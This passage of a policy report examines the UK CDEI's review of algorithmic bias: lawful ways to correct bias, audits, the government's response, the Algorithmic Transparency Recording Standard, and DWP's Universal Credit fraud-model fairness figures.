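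Changing the data can help whichever model the organisation later uses, but most such methods don't take the model's decisions into account. Changing the training process can preserve more of the model's accuracy, but it may mean retraining the model and often works for only one type of model. Adjusting the output is simpler, and an organisation can do it to software it bought, but it leaves the cause of the bias in place.

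The simplest adjustment to the output is also the most legally risky. Suppose the bank approves men who score at least 600 and women who score at least 560. A man who scores 580 is refused a loan that a woman with the same score would get, only because of his sex. This looks like direct discrimination, and good intentions do not generally make it lawful. If the bank set the thresholds by ethnicity instead, it would also need the customer's explicit consent or one of a few other exceptions under data protection law, because the equality-monitoring condition does not cover decisions about individuals.

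Resampling is safer because a bank that adds more women's past loans to its training data still judges every applicant by the same rule. If the new rule disadvantages some group, any discrimination would be indirect, and the CDEI thought the bank could probably justify it as a proportionate way to make the data representative. Cases in between, such as using sex to reweight a model during training, are harder. No court had ruled on them, and the CDEI could only advise organisations to consider each case and record their reasons. American software was little help because it often assumed that the four-fifths rule applied and that organisations had more freedom to favour disadvantaged groups.

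Car insurance shows how little the courts had settled. After the European Court of Justice stopped insurers from setting prices by sex, British insurers relied more on occupation, type of car and records of how people drove, and men still paid considerably more. Some of that difference may reflect real risk and some may be sex discrimination by proxy, but nobody had tested in court how to distinguish the two.

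Correcting a model with a fairness constraint usually makes it match its test data less closely. The CDEI argued that this trade-off between fairness and accuracy can be false. If the test data records whom biased managers hired, a model that disagrees with it more often may be choosing better people.

### Proof, impact assessments and audits

The Equality Act can reverse the burden of proof in a discrimination case. If the evidence suggests that discrimination occurred, the court will assume it did unless the organisation proves otherwise. A bank accused of treating women worse can't defend itself just by saying it didn't intend to. This rule ought to encourage firms to test their models and keep the results. But a claimant has to produce some evidence first, and a rejected applicant usually sees only the decision in their own case.

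Organisations already wrote two kinds of assessment that might have helped them address bias. Data protection law requires an impact assessment before high-risk uses of personal data, and public bodies often write equality impact assessments, although no law requires them to. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that the data protection assessments seldom dealt with bias. Organisations usually completed assessments once, at the start or end of a project, even though each retraining may change a model. There was also little evidence that assessments improved the systems they described.

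The CDEI therefore wanted a market for outside audits, perhaps with licensed auditors and recognised qualifications. Its model was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests face recognition software. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same images without needing to know how they work. In 2019 it compared results across demographic groups and found that many algorithms made far more errors, especially false matches, for women and people from ethnic minorities. Some algorithms had much smaller gaps between groups, and these were often the most accurate overall.

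This is a good model for face recognition, but it won't transfer easily to lending or hiring. NIST knows whether two photographs show the same person, but a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so an auditor can't fill in a table like the one above from the bank's records alone. The auditor would also need to know which fairness measure the bank had to meet, and British law didn't specify one.

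### What the eleven recommendations asked for

This table matches Recommendations 5 to 15 with the closest parts of the UK government's July 2021 reply.

| No. | Request | Closest answer in July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Government to keep funding diversity in the technology workforce | A forthcoming innovation strategy, building on schemes such as Women in Innovation |
| 6 | Government and regulators to explain how to collect and use data on protected characteristics | Nothing specific |
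| 7 | The Office for National Statistics (ONS) to open its secure research service to more organisations | Nothing |
| 8 | Government to support data partnerships that look for bias, with common standards from the ONS | Nothing specific |
| 9 | Sector regulators and industry bodies to write technical guidance on finding and reducing bias | A group of regulators would identify gaps |
| 10 | Government to explain what the Equality Act requires of organisations that use algorithms, including which corrections are lawful | Guidance from the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), for public functions only |
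| 11 | Government to change the law if that guidance proves inadequate | Nothing |
| 12 | The EHRC to make sure it can investigate algorithms | The EHRC was considering AI as a priority for 2022–25 |
| 13 | Regulators to look for algorithmic discrimination in their ordinary supervision | Work by the data protection and competition regulators that mentioned discrimination |
| 14 | Regulators to develop tools such as audit standards, certification and supervised trials | Nothing specific |
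| 15 | Regulators to coordinate guidance and investigations | The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and a working group of 32 regulators and other bodies |

The reply was most definite about meetings between regulators and offered least on data and the law. Recommendations 6, 7, 10 and 11 would have clarified what data a bank could collect and what it could then do about any gap it found.

### The case for a new law

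The CDEI concluded that Britain did not yet need a new regulator or new primary legislation. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, had called for an algorithms regulator. The CDEI replied that an algorithm is usually one part of a decision, such as one about a loan or a child's care, and that existing regulators already oversee these decisions. Separate rules for algorithms could also hold software and people to different standards on discrimination.

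On the day the review came out, one of its three independent advisers publicly supported its findings but said it should have gone further. Writing in *Reviewing bias is welcome* (2020) for the Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation, the adviser argued that voluntary guidance and self-regulation had not worked and that more guidance would not work either. The institute wanted an Accountability for Algorithms Act for systems used at work. The Act would require developers and employers to assess effects on equality in advance and make reasonable adjustments to prevent harm, and people would remain accountable for the design.

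The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The CDEI was right that algorithmic discrimination was already unlawful, and a second definition would have caused confusion. But the proposed Act was mainly meant to make organisations look for discrimination. Public bodies already had an equality duty that encouraged this. A private employer had no such duty, and could break the Equality Act for years without knowing, because that Act didn't require it to compare its results by race or sex. Guidance can explain how to make this comparison, but it can't require employers to do so.

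The review contains some of the best evidence for the adviser's side. It warned that a system relying on individual complaints may fail when people don't know an algorithm was involved, and it found that the EHRC could afford only a few large investigations. The CDEI also expected that Parliament would have to revisit the legislation as the use of algorithms grew. The adviser said less about who would enforce the new Act, though underfunding had already weakened enforcement of the existing duties and would do the same to a new one.

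### What followed

The review's clearest documented effect is in the UK government's 2021 reply. The government said that the working group would discuss how to carry out the review's recommendations, and set up a sub-group for this under the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The review can't have caused the creation of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which three regulators founded in July 2020, four months before the review came out.

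In December 2021 the CDEI expanded its plan for an audit market into a longer document, *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). In it, the CDEI promised to work on a pilot AI Standards Hub and on requirements that an auditor could check. The CDEI had called for such a market a year earlier, so some influence is very likely, though the official reasons were different. The AI Standards Hub's page on *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* presents the roadmap as a commitment from the National AI Strategy. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Artificial intelligence assurance good governance and the UK AI strategy*, quotes a description of it as a response to calls from industry and public bodies, including the Committee on Standards in Public Life. The CDEI's *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) then covered industry's views on what would advance the work.

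The review has a stronger link to the CDEI's June 2023 report on demographic data, because the CDEI had said in the review that it would consider further work on third parties that hold such data. The report examined those intermediaries and ways of inferring demographic characteristics from other data. It found few such intermediaries in the UK, and repeated the warning that inferred data could be inaccurate and intrusive.

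The government's AI white paper of March 2023 made fairness one of five principles for existing regulators to apply. It proposed no new regulator and, at first, no legal duty to follow the principles. This matches the CDEI's position, but it is weak evidence that the review influenced the white paper, because fairness was already a common principle in AI policy and appeared in the OECD principles that the UK had signed before the review.

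That October the government opened the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which offered up to £400,000 for new ways to tackle bias and had the EHRC and ICO as partners. The government's reasoning was close to the review's. It noted that many existing tools came from the United States and did not fit UK law. The four winning projects covered recruitment, finance, healthcare and higher education. This experimental work was useful, but its budget was very small for a problem that affects every large employer and lender.

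By September 2025, when the government published its roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance, bias was one of many risks that auditors might examine. The government thought it too early to certify audits and preferred to start with the auditors. It proposed a consortium to draft a code of ethics and define the skills auditors need. It also proposed an £11 million innovation fund, with a first round planned for spring 2026.

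It is unclear whether the government ever issued the Equality Act guidance called for in Recommendation 10. The EHRC published guidance for public bodies in 2022, a year later than planned, but this would not fulfil the recommendation on its own, because the guidance was also meant to cover private organisations and to specify which methods of correcting bias were lawful. Under Recommendation 11, ministers were to see how the guidance worked before deciding whether to amend the Act. In autumn 2021, before the EHRC's narrower guidance was published, they said they had no plans to amend it.

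## The duties of public bodies: checking for bias and publishing records

The Public Sector Equality Duty requires public bodies to have due regard to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality. In August 2020, three months before the review came out, the Court of Appeal applied this duty to an algorithm.

### The Bridges case

South Wales Police had been trying out live face recognition, which scans faces in public and compares them with a list of people the police want to find. In *Bridges v South Wales Police*, the court found that the force had breached the duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. There was no evidence that the software was biased.

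The equality duty helps people who suspect discrimination but have seen only their own result, because showing that the public body never checked for bias can be enough to establish a breach.

The CDEI inferred that public bodies have a general duty to consider effects on equality before they use an algorithm, and to keep checking for bias afterwards. This seems right, since retraining can make a fair model unfair. But the CDEI had done most of its work before the judgment and did not examine it in depth. It also remained unclear which steps were reasonable for a body that holds no records of people's race.

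The EHRC's 2022 guidance for public bodies was meant to help with such questions. According to the UK government, the EHRC consulted the CDEI and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI, on the draft. Public bodies already had to comply with the duty before the guidance came out.

### Recommendation 16: a duty to publish

A council that tests its software for bias does not have to tell anyone the result, or even that it uses the software. The CDEI found it difficult to learn which algorithms the public sector was using and where. In Recommendation 16, it asked the government to place a mandatory transparency obligation on all public sector organisations that use algorithms with "a significant influence on significant decisions affecting individuals". It suggested using the definition of the public sector in the Equality Act or the Freedom of Information Act, both of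 which cover councils and police forces.

An algorithm has a significant influence if its output is likely to make a real difference to the decision. A decision is significant if it directly affects someone's life. The CDEI took this second test from data protection law, where it applied to fully automated decisions, and extended it to decisions that also involve a person.

A tool that rates people as high, medium or low risk would pass both tests. A chatbot that suggests a page on a government website would not, because very little depends on which page it suggests. Software that produces a standard letter after an official has refused a claim would also be outside the scope because, although the refusal matters a great deal, the software had no part in it.

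For each algorithm within the scope, the public body would publish:

- how it decided to use an algorithm, including its impact assessments;
- what type of algorithm it is, what data the developers trained it on and the known limits of that data;
- how staff use the algorithm in the whole decision process and how they oversee it;
- what the body has done to make sure that it treats people fairly.

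The CDEI expected a general exemption from the duty to publish only for national security and defence. Where publishing could reveal a supplier's trade secrets or help fraudsters fool a fraud detector, it wanted public bodies to publish less detail instead of nothing.

The CDEI admitted that people could arguably already obtain all this information through freedom of information and data protection requests. But it is hard to ask about a tool without knowing that it exists. If public bodies all publish the same kinds of information, journalists and researchers can also compare them, and officials don't have to keep answering similar requests. Officials may also choose a tool more carefully if they know from the start that they will have to explain it in public.

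The CDEI relied on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's four requirements for useful transparency. Information should be accessible (people can find it easily), intelligible (they can understand it), useable (it addresses their concerns) and assessable (they can check the basis for any claim). Publishing more is therefore not always better. For example, a council that put its source code online would probably meet only the first requirement for most residents.

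### Recommendation 17: buying algorithms

Many public bodies buy their algorithms, but they remain accountable for the decisions they make with them. Technology firms had told the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, that public buyers rarely asked for products to be more explainable. Public bodies can't always make the supplier responsible for fairness. If a council supplies the training data, for example, the fairness of the model depends partly on the council's own records.

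Recommendation 17 asked the Cabinet Office and the Crown Commercial Service, which arranges purchasing agreements for the public sector, to add minimum standards for the ethical use of AI to their model contracts and agreements. The standards would cover transparency, explainability and continued testing for fairness. The CDEI was thinking especially of public bodies that acquire an algorithm without setting out to buy one. For example, a council might hire a company to run its housing service and then discover that the company uses an algorithm to rank applicants. The contract should let the council examine the algorithm and demand changes.

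The UK government responded in 2021 that the Crown Commercial Service had introduced a purchasing system for AI. Its suppliers are supposed to reduce bias, use diverse teams and be open about how they built their products. This helps buyers who know that the product is AI. However, the review had already mentioned a new AI purchasing framework, probably this one, and asked the government to go further by covering any contract that might bring in an algorithm. There is little sign that the government did so.

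### From a pilot to a requirement

Recommendation 16 had a much clearer result. The government promised a pilot in July 2021 and published the first version of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) that November. The standard is a template for describing an algorithmic tool, and the government publishes the completed records in an online repository. Government Transformation Magazine's *Algorithmic transparency promotes public trust around AI* reports that the CDEI developed the standard with the Cabinet Office's Central Digital and Data Office, so the CDEI directly helped carry out its own recommendation.

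Few public bodies used the standard while it was voluntary. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, of which the government had added 53 in the previous 12 months, which leaves six from the first two and a half years.

Sources give different dates for when the standard became mandatory because the UK government introduced the requirement in stages. It announced the requirement on 6 February 2024 and began introducing it in departments that March. It published the detailed rules on 17 December 2024 in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, dates the requirement to 2025, when departments were supposed to finish their first set of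 records.

They met that deadline, according to Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, but it applied only to tools that departments had identified by March 2025 and excluded the many agencies and other public bodies attached to departments. *Working in the open* therefore overstates the records' coverage when it says they give "a full picture" of how central government services use algorithms. The OECD article gave a total of 125 records in about April 2026, and the government does not seem to have published a later count. The repository continues to grow, with records from bodies such as the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services.

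The number of records is a poor measure of success, because the ATRS covers many tools that the review would have left out. A department must publish a record if a tool significantly influences a decision that affects the public, or if the tool interacts directly with the public. The ATRS therefore covers the chatbot that fell outside Recommendation 16. The Met Office has published a record on the supercomputer it uses to forecast the weather. In November 2026, the first fifty entries in the UK government's *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations* included two mortgage calculators, as well as tools for assessing the risk that people on probation will reoffend.

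The wider scope catches some risks that are easy to miss. For example, software that turns handwriting into text needs a record if a department uses it on application forms, because it may read some people's handwriting badly and harm their chances. It needs no record if the department uses it to digitise an archive.

It is still unknown whether the records increase public trust. In *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, BritainThinks asked members of the public what they wanted from such a standard. Participants wanted all the information to be available somewhere, but expected journalists and researchers to read it for them. BritainThinks thought that publication might raise understanding and trust slightly. The Government Digital Service evaluated the records' effect on trust in March 2026, but no findings appear to be public. It described the work as an analysis of published records,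 which can show whether the records are clear but not whether reading them increases trust in the government.

### How the standard compares with the proposal

| | Recommendation 16 | ATRS |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | All public sector organisations | Government departments, and attached public bodies that serve or regularly deal with the public |
| Legal basis | Mandatory, but the government would decide how | Government policy, with no Act behind it |
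| Tools covered | Those with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals | Those with a significant influence on decisions that affect the public, or that deal directly with the public |
| Fairness | Steps taken to ensure fair treatment | Impact assessments, risks and sensitive data, but no separate field for results by group |
| Penalty for not publishing | Not specified | None in the policy |

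The biggest difference is that councils and police forces do not have to publish records. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* only encourages the wider public sector to use the standard. In June 2026, the search menu of *Algorithmic transparency records* named nine councils and two police organisations, though it did not list every publisher. Policing and local government were two of the review's four sectors, yet a police force could still introduce another tool like Durham's HART without publishing a record.

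Making compliance with the ATRS a legal duty would probably solve this more reliably than further encouragement. Ministers can tell departments what to do, but councils and police forces have their own elected leaders and budgets. A law could also create enforcement powers. If a public body wrongly refuses a freedom of information request, the ICO can order it to release the information, but the ATRS policy gives nobody a similar power over a missing record. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that people often do not know when AI is affecting their rights, and describes the law on AI as "patchy and confused".

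The policy's exemptions follow freedom of information law. Officials are supposed to write a full record, imagine that someone has requested it, and remove only what they could lawfully withhold. Where possible, they should replace sensitive details with a broader description. They may leave a tool out only in rare cases, when even its existence must stay secret.

### The benefit fraud model

For example, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance if they can't wait for their first payment. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and DWP sends the riskiest requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says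 the model profiles around one million people a year.

DWP analysed the model for bias in February 2024, the month the government announced that the ATRS would be mandatory. It did not publish the results, and said in its annual report that year only that they raised no immediate concerns. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* quotes DWP's explanation that more detail would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates".

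The Public Law Project, a legal charity, then obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. *Revealed* (Booth, 2024) reported it in *The Guardian* on 6 December. The 11-page document described statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP had blacked out the details, so readers could not tell which age groups were more likely to be wrongly picked out or how the model treated different nationalities (Computer Weekly, *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). DWP had not analysed race or sex.

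The ATRS therefore played no part in this disclosure. Parliament had more effect on the next one. DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias after the Public Accounts Committee said it had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. DWP published the figures in July 2025 in a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

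DWP compared how often the model referred each group's requests to an employee and how often those referrals were correct. It counted a referral as correct if the employee declined the request. It published only ratios between groups, so the last column below uses invented figures for the comparison group of 10 referrals per 1,000 requests, five of them wrong.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct | Wrong referrals per 1,000 requests (example) |
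|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times | 7 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times | 20 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times | 12 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times | 7 |

The worst result in this table is for people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them far more often than people aged 35 to 44, and the referrals were much less likely to be correct. People aged 66 or over were 49 times as likely to be referred, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP said it would retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

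Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals, which is close to the predictive parity that COMPAS's maker defended. But because the model referred non-UK nationals so much more often, it made more than twice as many wrong referrals per request for them as for UK nationals. This is true whatever starting point the example uses.

DWP called the result for couples "good" because both ratios were below one. This is a weak test, since the model referred couples almost as often as single claimants even though referrals of couples were only a quarter as likely to be correct.

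A wrong referral usually does limited harm. The median delay was one day, though some people may have waited much longer, and people ask for advances because they need money quickly. To discourage staff from simply trusting the model, DWP sensibly mixes in some low-risk requests and does not tell staff which requests the model chose or how it scored them. The model's benefit is also fairly small. Employees declined about 2,300 correctly flagged requests a year, or less than 0.2% of the total, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

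DWP published its ATRS record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, on 16 December 2025, a year after the story in *The Guardian*. The record explains clearly what the model is for and what happens after a referral. But DWP withheld 17 fields under the law enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, including those on how often it uses the model, how much data it trained the model on and how it cleaned that data. DWP repeated that it had minimal concerns about fairness and linked to the July assessment. Readers can check that claim only by following the link, so the record partly meets O'Neill's fourth requirement.

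The assessment still tests only one characteristic that the Equality Act protects, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional equality questions. DWP treated nationality as unprotected, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of race, as that includes nationality.

The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, saw confidential information about the model and accepted DWP's assurance that it did not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. That assurance does not explain why the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals in 2024–25. Other data may have acted as a proxy for nationality, or fraudsters may have claimed to be foreign more often. DWP has at least looked for bias, which South Wales Police had not. But the equality duty also covers race and sex, and DWP could survey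 a sample of claimants if its optional questions keep getting too few answers.
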